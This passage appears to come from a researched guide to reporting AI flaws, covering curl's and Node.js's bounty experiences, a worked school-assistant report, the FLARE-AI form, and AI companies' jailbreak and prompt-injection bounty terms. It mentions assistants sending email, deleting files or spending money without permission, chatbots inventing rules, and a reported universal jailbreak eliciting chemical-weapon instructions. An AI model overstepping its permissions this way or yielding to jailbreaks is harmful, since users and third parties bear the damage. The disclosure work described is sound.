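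Stenberg's blog posts, collected with *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se), give the figures behind the decision to stop paying bounties. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. The team ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 and left HackerOne, then returned to it in March without offering rewards.

By then the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to about 15 or 16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of one of Stenberg's posts. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied that the tools had changed, not curl (bagder, 2026). Better tools probably do explain much of the improvement. But curl had stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier, and Stenberg had noticed reports dry up afterwards, so the loss of easy money may also have driven away some of the worst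 reporters.

Better reports made more work for the curl team. By late May it was getting more than one a day, double the rate of 2025, and it refused all vulnerability reports in July. Since 26 October it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that slop has been practically gone since the spring and that all of the several hundred recent reports involved AI in some way. In November, an automated scanner run by Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected four.

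### What a reputation score can and cannot do

A reputation score is attractive because maintainers can apply it before reading a report. It probably removes some bad reports, since a person who has sent ten false alarms is likely to send another. It works less well against reports that exaggerate the importance of a real bug, which are now the more common problem at both projects. Anthropic is a very well-known reporter, but eight in nine of its scanner's claims were not vulnerabilities by curl's standards.

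The Signal requirement burdens people with a first finding. NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* argues that they are not shut out because they can still use Slack. That is a fair answer for a working programmer, but a pupil who has found one flaw and may never find another would have to join an unfamiliar chat service, look up the right people and send a private message to a stranger. She could build up a score with other projects first, but only by finding more vulnerabilities. Stenberg rejected an entry fee for reporters partly because it would put off some people with real findings, and the same objection applies to a required score. He writes on daniel.haxx.se that most reports to projects like curl come from people who have never reported anything to the project before. Some of them will have a record elsewhere, but a strict threshold would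 still shut out many.

A project loses less by turning away a valid first report if someone else will soon send the same one, as often happens with code. The OpenJS Foundation describes the reports to Node.js as highly duplicated, and its security lead regards the findings as effectively public because anyone with a capable AI model could produce them. Turning reports away also gives volunteers more time for repairs. On these facts, the restriction looks defensible, even if it is hard on a few honest beginners.

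With a chatbot, if the student gives up on her report about the cold remedies, nobody else may send one, because most customers will believe the answer and few will check the leaflet. Flaws in its answers in a dialect that the company's staff don't speak may go unreported for the same reason if the person who finds them gives up. A large AI company can also pay people to read reports, which Node.js can't. Its reviewers will see many invalid reports, including leaks that the chatbot invented and users reported in good faith, but the people best placed to notice these flaws will usually have no reputation as security researchers.

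An AI company would do better to limit how many reports a newcomer can have open at once. This would do little against a thousand strangers who each send one report, but it would stop a single person from pasting in 45 claims from a scanner. The limit wouldn't affect the student, who has only one report to send.

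## How to write a report and where to send it

A finder with only one report has good reason to get it right the first time. Apple limits how many reports a researcher can submit and enforces a 30-day cooldown, because AI-written reports of imaginary vulnerabilities were clogging its review process. According to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, the Italian startup Bynario found a serious vulnerability in Apple's computers but couldn't report it because Apple had blocked further submissions. Apple has since contacted Bynario. Researchers can request a higher limit, though a beginner may not know this.

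An AI system may also be the first to read a report. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that HackerOne has begun using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, leaves 70% of its triage entirely to AI. Such a system is less likely to dismiss a specific report than a message that a chatbot "gives bad advice", which could easily look like spam.

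### What to put in a report

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard report for AI flaws, modeled partly on security practice. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the report covers the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags that help the recipient set priorities. In plain language, a finder should write down:

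- the product's name, and its version if the screen shows one
- how she reached it, such as a website, a phone app or a school account
- the date and time
- what she typed and what happened
- what should have happened, and how she knows
- how to make it happen again, and how often it does
- who could be harmed
- whether the flaw is already public, and whom else she has told

Developers told Longpre and colleagues, the team behind FLARE-AI, that they need the model, version, access route and location. The access route matters because one model can behave differently in different products. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people reach it through Anthropic's website, through other companies' software or by connecting their own programs to it. Location matters because laws differ between countries. Most forms collect only the model's name, so the finder should add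 the rest.

Often only the finder can explain what should have happened. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague says that AI is less reliable at finding weaknesses that depend on how a business operates, such as a refund process someone can abuse. Recognizing them requires understanding the intended process. Sprague's company sells the work of human testers, so she has an interest in saying this, but the point applies well to a school or a pharmacy.

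Recipients also told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how quickly to act. Of the 12 reporting systems the team studied, only CERT/CC's and Google's had a field for this.

The finder can leave out the cause of the flaw. Academic researchers doubted that finders could tell whether a bad answer came from training data or a system prompt, especially in a closed system. A wrong guess can also mislead whoever reads the report, as Uzonyi's mention of prompt injection might have done.

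### A worked report

Suppose a school offers a study assistant on its homework site. A pupil asks it whether she can hand in an essay late, and it tells her about a rule the school doesn't have. She sends this email to the school office:

> Subject: Study assistant invents a rule about late essays
>
> The study assistant on our homework site sometimes tells pupils about a school rule that does not exist.
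>
> On Tuesday 3 November 2026, at about 17:10, I opened the assistant in a web browser on my laptop, using my school account. The page shows no version number. In a new chat I typed "Can I hand in my history essay late?" The assistant answered that pupils can hand in any essay up to three days late without losing marks.
>
> Page 12 of the school handbook says that an essay loses 10% of its marks for each day it is late. The assistant should have given that rule or told me to ask my teacher.
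>
> Between 17:30 and 18:00 I asked the same question in another 20 new chats. Seven of those answers contained the invented rule, and the other 13 told me to ask my teacher.
>
> A pupil who believed the assistant and handed in an essay three days late would lose 30% of the marks. I don't know if this has happened to anyone.
>
> I have told only my history teacher, and I have not posted about it. I attach a screenshot of the first answer and the text of the other 20. Could you please send this to the company that makes the assistant? My teacher has agreed to pass on any questions.

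The email needs no technical terms. Anyone can check the claim against the handbook page within a minute, and the company can check the count using the text of all 20 answers. The pupil also says what she doesn't know, so the reader doesn't have to guess whether someone has already lost marks.

She writes to the school because, like the pharmacy, it can warn users before the company that makes the assistant changes anything. She may not know which model the assistant uses, but the company does and can tell the model's developer if the problem is in the model.

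### Reporting how often it happens

Seven failures in 20 attempts is a rate of 35%. With so few attempts, however, luck could easily have produced five failures or nine. A *confidence interval* shows how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the rate she saw. The Wilson interval suits small counts like these. It uses the observed rate p, the number of attempts n, and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

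middle = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = (0.35 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.374

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.1174 ÷ 1.192 = 0.193

Subtracting and adding the half-width gives an interval from about 18% to 57%. If many finders ran tests like this one, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The simpler formula in many textbooks works badly when failures are rare. For one failure in 20, it gives an impossible lower limit of about −5%, while Wilson's interval runs from about 1% to 24%.

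A pupil who finds this too much can just write "7 out of 20", because the recipient can work out the interval from those two numbers. She should give the counts even if she also gives the percentage, because "35%" could mean 7 in 20 or 70 in 200, and the interval for 70 in 200 is much narrower, from about 29% to 42%.

She doesn't need 200 attempts, though, because twenty are enough to show the company that the problem is real and easy to find. Even if the true rate were only 18%, an engineer who tried the question ten times would have about an 86% chance of seeing the invented rule at least once.

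Each attempt needs a new chat, because a model reads the earlier messages in a conversation and may repeat its own mistake. If the product remembers things between chats, the pupil should switch that feature off. She should keep the wording the same, choose the number of attempts before she starts, and count every one. She should leave out the accidental discovery because it was the reason she began testing. Including it would raise the rate to 8 in 21, or 38%. Longpre and Appel point out that some companies' terms forbid automatic data collection, so typing the questions by hand is safer than using a script.

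The interval accounts only for random sampling variation. Changing the wording or testing a later version of the assistant could give a different rate, so the report should include the exact question and the date.

If the pupil had seen no failures in her 20 further attempts, she should still have sent the report. The Wilson interval for 0 in 20 extends to about 16%, and a flaw that affects one pupil in ten could easily not appear in a test of that size.

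### When not to try again

Repetition is harmless when the worst result is another made-up rule about essays. It is wrong when each attempt could do damage.

If a chatbot shows what may be a stranger's private data, the finder should stop and note the exact time and any ID the product gives the conversation. FLARE-AI has an optional field for this ID because the company can use it to find the exchange in its logs. A few words of the text are usually enough for a first report, and she can provide the rest if the company asks. She shouldn't create a public link to the conversation to show someone what she saw.

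One answer is also enough to report if it contains dangerous instructions. Her first message can name the subject in general terms and ask for a private way to send the details. She should also stop testing if an assistant has sent an email, deleted a file or spent money without permission, since it could do so again in a second test.

In these cases, the finder can write, "I saw this once and did not try it again because that might have shown me more private data." The reviewer then knows that the finder chose not to measure how often the problem occurs.

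A finder should not try to reproduce sexual material involving children, save it or attach it to an ordinary report, because even possessing or sending it as evidence may be illegal. Child-safety experts told the FLARE-AI team that reports of it should go to specialist bodies such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. They worried most that a reporting form could itself spread illegal material. Of the 12 reporting systems the team surveyed, only the AI Incident Database's form gave guidance on such material, although Google had a separate route for reporting illegal content.

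### Twelve forms compared

Finding the right form can take longer than writing the report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organizations and incident databases. They found that many AI researchers did not know these options existed, and that companies often had two or three addresses for different kinds of problem.

The shortest form, OpenAI's on Bugcrowd, had 7 fields, and the longest, for MITRE's ATLAS project on attacks against AI, had 53. The number of required fields ranged from 4 to about 20. A longer form can reduce follow-up questions, but some reporters will give up before finishing it. Someone whose finding affects many companies may have to fill in a form for each one. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting to a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

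Only three of the 12 systems let reporters stay anonymous: CERT/CC's, the AI Incident Database's, and Anthropic's form on HackerOne. The team looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025, and it may no longer allow anonymous reports. According to Ng, in the third quarter of 2026 HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identities before submitting reports.

Nine systems had some route to public disclosure, and eight had a process for coordinating with other organizations. But three of those eight belong to AI companies, which seldom seem to share reports with competitors. A finder who wants other companies to know about the flaw should ask the recipient whether it will tell them, and contact them herself if it won't.

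### How FLARE-AI works

FLARE-AI is meant to replace many of these forms with one. Between June and August 2025, its makers consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The largest groups were 14 academic researchers, nine people from AI developers and six from incident databases. The others came from safety organizations, coordinators, bug bounty platforms and policy bodies. The experts saw early versions of the form and commented on which questions to include, how to word them and which to make required.

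People who send reports wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more detail, so the form's makers settled on a short required section and many optional questions that appear only when relevant. Other changes help beginners by showing definitions when the user points at a technical term and by making contact details optional. The makers also changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because the old one seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

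No pupils, teachers or ordinary customers appear among the groups consulted, and most of the organizations were in North America and Europe. The security researchers' trial reports helped to improve the form and show that specialists could use it, but they are weak evidence that a fourteen-year-old could finish it alone.

The reporter goes through eight steps, starting with the three yes-or-no questions about harm, bad intent and sexual material involving children. If the answer to the third is yes, the ordinary report stops and the reporter is shown directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which of four types the report is. The pupil reporting the study assistant would answer no to both, since she knows of no harm and nobody could do much with a false rule about essays. She would therefore be filing a hazard report and could skip the questions about attackers.

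Six fields are compulsory:

- an identifier for the reporter
- the system
- the type of flaw
- a description
- the kinds of impact
- the time

The form can have up to 30 fields, including the optional ones. The steps to reproduce the flaw, its failure rate and whether it is public are optional. A pupil who filled in only the compulsory fields could leave out some of the most useful parts of her email. She should paste the whole email into the description, or at least add the failure rate of 7 out of 20 and the exact question.

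FLARE-AI then produces a *machine-readable* file, a text file with a standard label on each piece of information. A recipient's software can use the labels to send a privacy problem to the privacy team, for example, or to group reports about the same model. The reporter can download the file without FLARE-AI storing a copy on its servers. The paper's sample file shows the reporter's email address in readable text, so anyone who wants to stay anonymous should check the file before sending it.

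In the last step, the reporter chooses the recipients. FLARE-AI preselects developers, coordinators and databases based on her answers, and she can change the selection. She should read this list carefully, because some of the databases are public. FLARE-AI is designed to send these only the public part of a report, but if someone could exploit the flaw, it is safer to leave them out until the developer has had a chance to fix it.

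### What FLARE-AI could deliver at launch

The paper describes automatic delivery to any of dozens of organizations. But when Zhu and colleagues announced the site's launch on 1 July 2026, they called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, the reporter got a list of suitable recipients and a file to download. They said they were working on full delivery, but they do not appear to have announced it since. Until they do, a finder should download her report, send it to the developer herself, and assume nobody has received it until someone replies.

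Nobody has yet published evidence that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues list its effects on reporting, triage and coordination as questions for later research. Specialists mentioned in the Argentine news report *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas* (El Destape) expect it to have trouble filtering out irrelevant reports and gaining the support of bodies with enough authority to validate cases. Filtering could become harder as more people use the tool, because one person can send the same bad report to ten companies in one click.

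FLARE-AI also does less than the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel proposed in 2025. The center would pass reports along the whole supply chain, set a waiting period before sensitive flaws are published, and handle requests to extend it. FLARE-AI can pass on a reporter's publication plans, but someone else has to negotiate them.

Its recipients are mainly AI developers, security agencies, coordinators and databases. The pupil could use it to reach the model's developer, but she would still have to tell her school.

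### What CERT/CC and the databases do with a report

CERT/CC takes reports through VINCE, its online system for coordinating disclosure, and FLARE-AI's makers have built a connection to it. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and a related team for AI security incidents review each report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and companies that build the model into other products. They can also publish a vulnerability note, a public notice about the flaw for users and companies.

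The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository are public collections. The table's descriptions and field counts come from the FLARE-AI survey.

| Recipient | What it collects | What it does with reports | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any company's products | Coordinates disclosure with the companies affected | 23–29 |
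| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | Supports the response and analyzes the threat | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacks on AI systems | Studies attackers' methods and possible defenses | 53 |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards | Adds them to a public catalog and looks for trends | 13–19 |
| AIID | Mainly incidents that have appeared in the news | Groups and classifies them so that others can study trends | 19 |
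| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies | Lists them publicly to make AI more transparent | 10 |

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has also designed a 29-field form for reporting AI incidents. The public could not submit it when the FLARE-AI team did its survey, but some governments, including the Dutch government, were using it to share information internally.

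The databases collect reports but don't fix flaws, so a flaw reported only to them may go unfixed. Collecting reports can reveal patterns that no single school could discover by itself. One invented school rule is a small problem, but 50 similar entries from different schools would suggest that study assistants often make up rules. The databases can reveal such patterns only if people add cases that never reached the news.

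In the United States, the White House has created a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle by executive order. It handles vulnerabilities that AI finds in ordinary software, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains, and discloses them through VINCE. It is not the place to report a chatbot's bad answer. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 18 June, is more relevant. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a voluntary reporting program and, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, support common definitions and a national database. The sponsors' announcement, *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security* (Office of Rep. Deborah Ross), describes a program through which AI developers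 disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, so a pupil may not be able to use it directly even if the bill passes.

CERT/CC would probably not take up the report about the study assistant either, since nobody could exploit the invented rule. AVID is a better match because it accepts reports of hazards. But the school and the company that makes the assistant are the ones who can stop pupils from losing marks, and the pupil can reach both with the email she has already written.

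## What AI companies accept, and on what terms

The pupil's email is clear enough for anyone to check, but many AI companies' reporting programs would not cover an invented school rule. Most of these programs grew out of computer security, and their terms mainly concern break-ins and leaks. Piao and colleagues looked for reporting channels at 264 AI companies, found them at 168, and studied which problems those 168 accept reports about.

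### What 264 companies' policies cover

The team chose companies from lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm. It left out businesses that put someone else's chatbot on their website, so the pharmacy and the school would not be in the sample. For each company, the researchers searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, where websites list their security contacts.

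Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labeled each by topic. Two of them separately labeled the same 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect, so the labels look reliable.

Piao and colleagues sorted the 264 companies into three groups:

- *proactive* (46 companies, 17%), which tell finders how to report AI flaws or which ones they accept
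- *silent* (115 companies, 44%), which accept reports but don't mention AI flaws
- *restrictive* (103 companies, 39%), which refuse AI reports or have no channel at all

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, because only seven of those 103 companies refuse AI reports outright. The seven include Tripadvisor and the Brazilian bank Nubank, which describes its refusal as temporary. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind. Companies that don't mention AI in their policies don't always refuse AI reports either. The company behind the code editor Cursor has such a policy but has fixed vulnerabilities that involved prompt injection.

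Companies are most willing to accept reports of AI flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine policies that mention unauthorized access to data accept reports of it, and ten of the 14 that mention prompt injection accept reports of that. Only three of the 11 that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them (27%), compared with ten of 22 for harmful output (45%) and one of seven for hallucinations (14%, although the study's introduction gives 17%).

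These percentages are easy to misread because they cover only the companies that mention the problem. Three companies make up 27% of the 11 that discuss jailbreaks but only about 1% of the whole sample.

Most companies exclude the problems that most often reach the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents that the team linked to companies in its sample, but only 5% of the companies accept reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which probably exaggerates the share of misinformation and misses security failures that get little publicity, but the gap is too wide for this bias to explain all of it.

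A few companies are more welcoming. The travel site Skyscanner gives testers an example query for finding bias. Priceline, another travel site, considers AI flaws case by case and pays for those that someone could meaningfully exploit. Of 33 bounty programs that publish prices for AI flaws, 20 pay the same as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most other flaws, and four pay less.

Policies change quickly, so a finder should read the current version before sending a report. The team counted 205 changes to the AI parts of policies between 2018 and August 2025, and the leading companies have opened new programs since then.

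### OpenAI's security and safety bounties

OpenAI runs one public bounty for security and another for safety. The Security Bug Bounty covers ordinary vulnerabilities, such as a way to use features or data without permission. An exceptional critical finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). That maximum doesn't indicate what most people get. Uzonyi's report about a stranger's medical record earned $2,000, although the report had the top priority rating. A 2024 version of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd requires finders to keep the details confidential until the company authorizes their release, which it aims to do within 90 days.

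In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers prompt injection that hijacks a user's AI agent, harmful actions by OpenAI's own agents, leaks of the company's secrets and ways around account bans. The highest payment at launch was $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's staff can move reports between the safety and security bounties, so choosing the wrong one shouldn't matter much.

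OpenAI requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time to qualify. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If 1,000 people's agents read a web page with hidden instructions that work 30% of the time, about 300 people will be affected, yet OpenAI could reject the report.

The student's finding about the cold remedies would probably fail too. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* describes further conditions, including that an attacker could use the flaw to cause material harm and that clear steps would fix it. The pharmacy's chatbot can give bad advice without being attacked. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy, but the student would still have to show that the fault lay in an OpenAI product and not in how the pharmacy had set it up.

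OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. The company instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular dangers, such as AI help with biological weapons, and researchers apply to join. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms under which an NDA covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Someone who finds a jailbreak between campaigns can't use this route, which is one reason Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programs to stay open all year and cover more kinds of harm.

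### Anthropic's three programs

Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne pays for vulnerabilities in its code and infrastructure. The May 2026 rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to its "modelbugbounty" mailbox instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) lists a different mailbox, "usersafety", for the same kinds of problem. The bounty rules are newer, so their address is the safer choice.

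Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days. It says it supports finders' right to publish, but they have to wait for its written confirmation first, and its rules set no deadline for sending that confirmation. Finders may report similar vulnerabilities to other companies.

Anthropic runs a closed program for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that produces detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Only accepted participants see the questions, and they get free access to a model for testing. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, was aimed at experienced red teamers and people who had already shown skill at finding jailbreaks.

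Participants in Anthropic's program must sign an NDA. They may tell people that the program exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. Anthropic sets payments using an internal rubric.

In July 2026, along with its draft severity scale, Anthropic announced a HackerOne program for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the program pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, tell other affected companies, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic.

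| Program | What it accepts | Payment | Who can take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities | Up to $172,000 | The public | After OpenAI authorizes it (2024 rules) |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Mainly attacks on AI agents, leaks of company secrets and evasion of account controls | Up to $7,500 at launch | The public, by application | Not stated in the announcement |
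| OpenAI private campaigns | Jailbreaks on chosen subjects, such as biology | A bounty | Accepted applicants | Restricted by an NDA |
| Anthropic security bounty | Vulnerabilities in code and infrastructure | A bounty | The public | After Anthropic's written confirmation |
| Anthropic model safety program | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | Up to $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, under an NDA |
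| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 | None | The public | Once the timing is agreed with Anthropic |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks more openly because of outside pressure, not because they are less dangerous. The US government had reportedly forced the suspension of Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports about them. The timing fits this explanation, but the difference between cyber and biological risks may also matter. A software maker can quickly patch a known vulnerability, but there is no equally quick fix for a biological threat. Test questions also stop being useful if people can prepare for them. These are good reasons to keep dangerous answers and the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to stop a finder from mentioning that she once found a jailbreak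 that no longer works.

If Claude gives a parent the wrong dose for a children's syrup, the error doesn't fall under any of Anthropic's three programs. The parent could email the model safety mailbox, but Anthropic's promise to reply within three days applies to the security bounty, not to that mailbox.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and problems with a model's content from their vulnerability programs, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The programs focus on problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. Piao and colleagues nevertheless place Google and Meta, along with Anthropic, among nine "active supporters" of AI reports. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can give clear instructions for reporting attacks on its AI systems and pay well for those reports while refusing reports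 about what its chatbot says.

Google prefers people to report bad answers inside the product. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no acknowledgment and had no way to track their report. A separate form for unlawful content comes with a warning that Google may take no action.

These buttons are useless for reporting a serious jailbreak, because the form has no place to describe the method. They work better for the cold remedies, where the answer itself is the problem and Google can see the question that led to it. A thumbs-down also takes only a few seconds, but it would not let the student explain what the leaflets say, and she would never learn whether anyone had read her complaint. She should use the button and also write to the pharmacy.

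### Why companies exclude jailbreaks

In the policies that Piao and colleagues read, the most common reason for excluding AI flaws is a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight companies cite. Seven regard some of the behavior as normal for a language model, and five mention that testers can't reliably reproduce it. Google says it rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that model safety problems don't suit a bounty because engineers can't fix them directly, one at a time.

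The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is right about many jailbreaks, such as tricking a chatbot into swearing. It is wrong when the chatbot's answer helps the user hurt someone else, who may never have used the chatbot.

The argument about repair is stronger. Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's filter for the technique reported in Fable 5 supports their point, although it also catches harmless requests.

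Piao and colleagues don't insist that companies include harmful or false answers in their bounties, but recommend that companies at least provide a way to report them and track trends. They argue in the companies' favor that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in an abusive letter, though the comparison is less convincing for a chatbot that writes the letter itself.

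That seems the right limit, because chatbots make too many mistakes for a company to pay for each one. The company can still read reports about hallucinations without paying for them. The most worrying exclusions described here leave the finder with no one to write to, or with an address where no one answers.

### An unanswered report to SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI asks people to email problems with its models to a safety mailbox. In the article he wrote with Gleave, Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety program MATS, says he reported a universal jailbreak this way in October 2025. He says he attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

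The article includes no response from the company, and one case can't show how it handles reports in general. SpaceXAI may have fixed the problem without telling him. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether the company fixed the problem or never read the email, so she doesn't know whether other people are still in danger or whether it is safe to discuss what she found.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may have a reason to stay silent. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew of the danger, and someone who is later harmed could use that record in court to prove negligence. Legal scholars raised this possibility in 2024. As evidence that companies worry about lawsuits, they cite OpenAI's support in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI. OpenAI later retreated from that support. This is weak evidence about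 SpaceXAI, a different company, whose silence could also be explained by having too few staff to handle its email.

### Legal duties to report and reply

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to notify a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents, and manufacturers must also inform the affected users.

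An outside report can start the legal deadline if it contains reliable evidence of an attack. A finder who shows that a malicious web page has already made an AI app send out its users' emails may trigger a legal duty. The student with the cold remedies would not, because nobody has attacked the chatbot. The act also doesn't cover every online service, and may not cover a chatbot that exists only on a website.

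From 11 December 2027, manufacturers covered by the act will need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for vulnerability reports. They will also have to report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes or maintains that component. This should help finders who can't tell which company's model is inside an app. In the meantime, Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward reports to its developer or tell finders which model they use.

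AI-specific laws mostly require companies to report incidents, usually after someone has already been hurt. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can also report these incidents to the office, but the definition is too narrow to include bad advice about cold remedies.

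Under all three laws, the company must inform the authorities, and in some cases its users, but the finder has no right to an answer. California requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to certain employees who report serious dangers through an internal channel, but not to customers who report the same dangers from outside.

A finder therefore depends mostly on what the company has promised. Piao and colleagues found commitments on things like response times in 65% of the policies that mention AI and 31% of those that don't. The pharmacy may have made no promises, so the student should ask in her email when she can expect a reply and whether the pharmacy will forward her report to the model's developer.

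## What the law and safe harbors permit

The pharmacy has promised the student nothing, but she faces little legal risk for asking its chatbot the same question three times, because the pharmacy offers the chatbot to the public and she used it in the ordinary way. The legal risk is harder to predict when a finder does something the owner didn't intend, such as opening a stranger's page or logging in as a friend.

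### Authorization and good faith

*Authorization* is permission, from someone entitled to give it, to use all or part of a computer system. Everyone has permission to read a website's public pages, and a password usually gives one person permission to use one account. A company's disclosure policy can also authorize testing that its ordinary terms forbid.

*Good faith* depends on the finder's purpose and how carefully she acts. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy requires that a researcher's only purpose be to find a reportable vulnerability and that she do no more than necessary to prove it exists. Someone who downloads a thousand records to prove that one is exposed would fail this test, even if she meant well.

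Liability under computer-misuse laws depends mostly on whether the finder had authorization, and acting in good faith doesn't provide it. Someone who climbs through a neighbor's open window to warn him about it has still entered his house without permission. Good faith tends to matter later, when a prosecutor or company decides what to do about the finder.

She faces four separate risks, and a promise that removes one may leave the others in place.

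| Risk | Who can act | What may protect the finder |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecution | A public prosecutor | Authorization, a defense in law, or a policy against charging |
| Civil claim | The company or another injured party | Authorization, or a promise not to sue |
| Account suspension | The company, without going to court | A promise to keep or restore the account |
| Possession of illegal material | A public prosecutor | A few narrow defenses, whatever the company has agreed to |

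Suspension is the easiest of these for a company to impose. The company doesn't have to prove harm, and an automatic filter can close an account within seconds of a suspicious question.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or by going beyond the access one has. The basic offense carries up to a year in prison, and the maximum rises if, for example, the person did it for money. A company can also sue under the act, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating what the finder did.

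The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for work. The court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because liability under the act depends on whether a person may enter that part of the system, not on why he entered it. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can make access unauthorized, or whether a contract can too.

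Jailbreaks are hard to classify under *Van Buren*'s test of whether the gate to a computer, or to part of it, is open or closed. The user is allowed to talk to the model, but the company's terms forbid her to get around its safeguards. Those safeguards are technical, but they don't block access to a separate part of the computer, so it is open to argument whether a chatbot's refusal counts as a closed gate.

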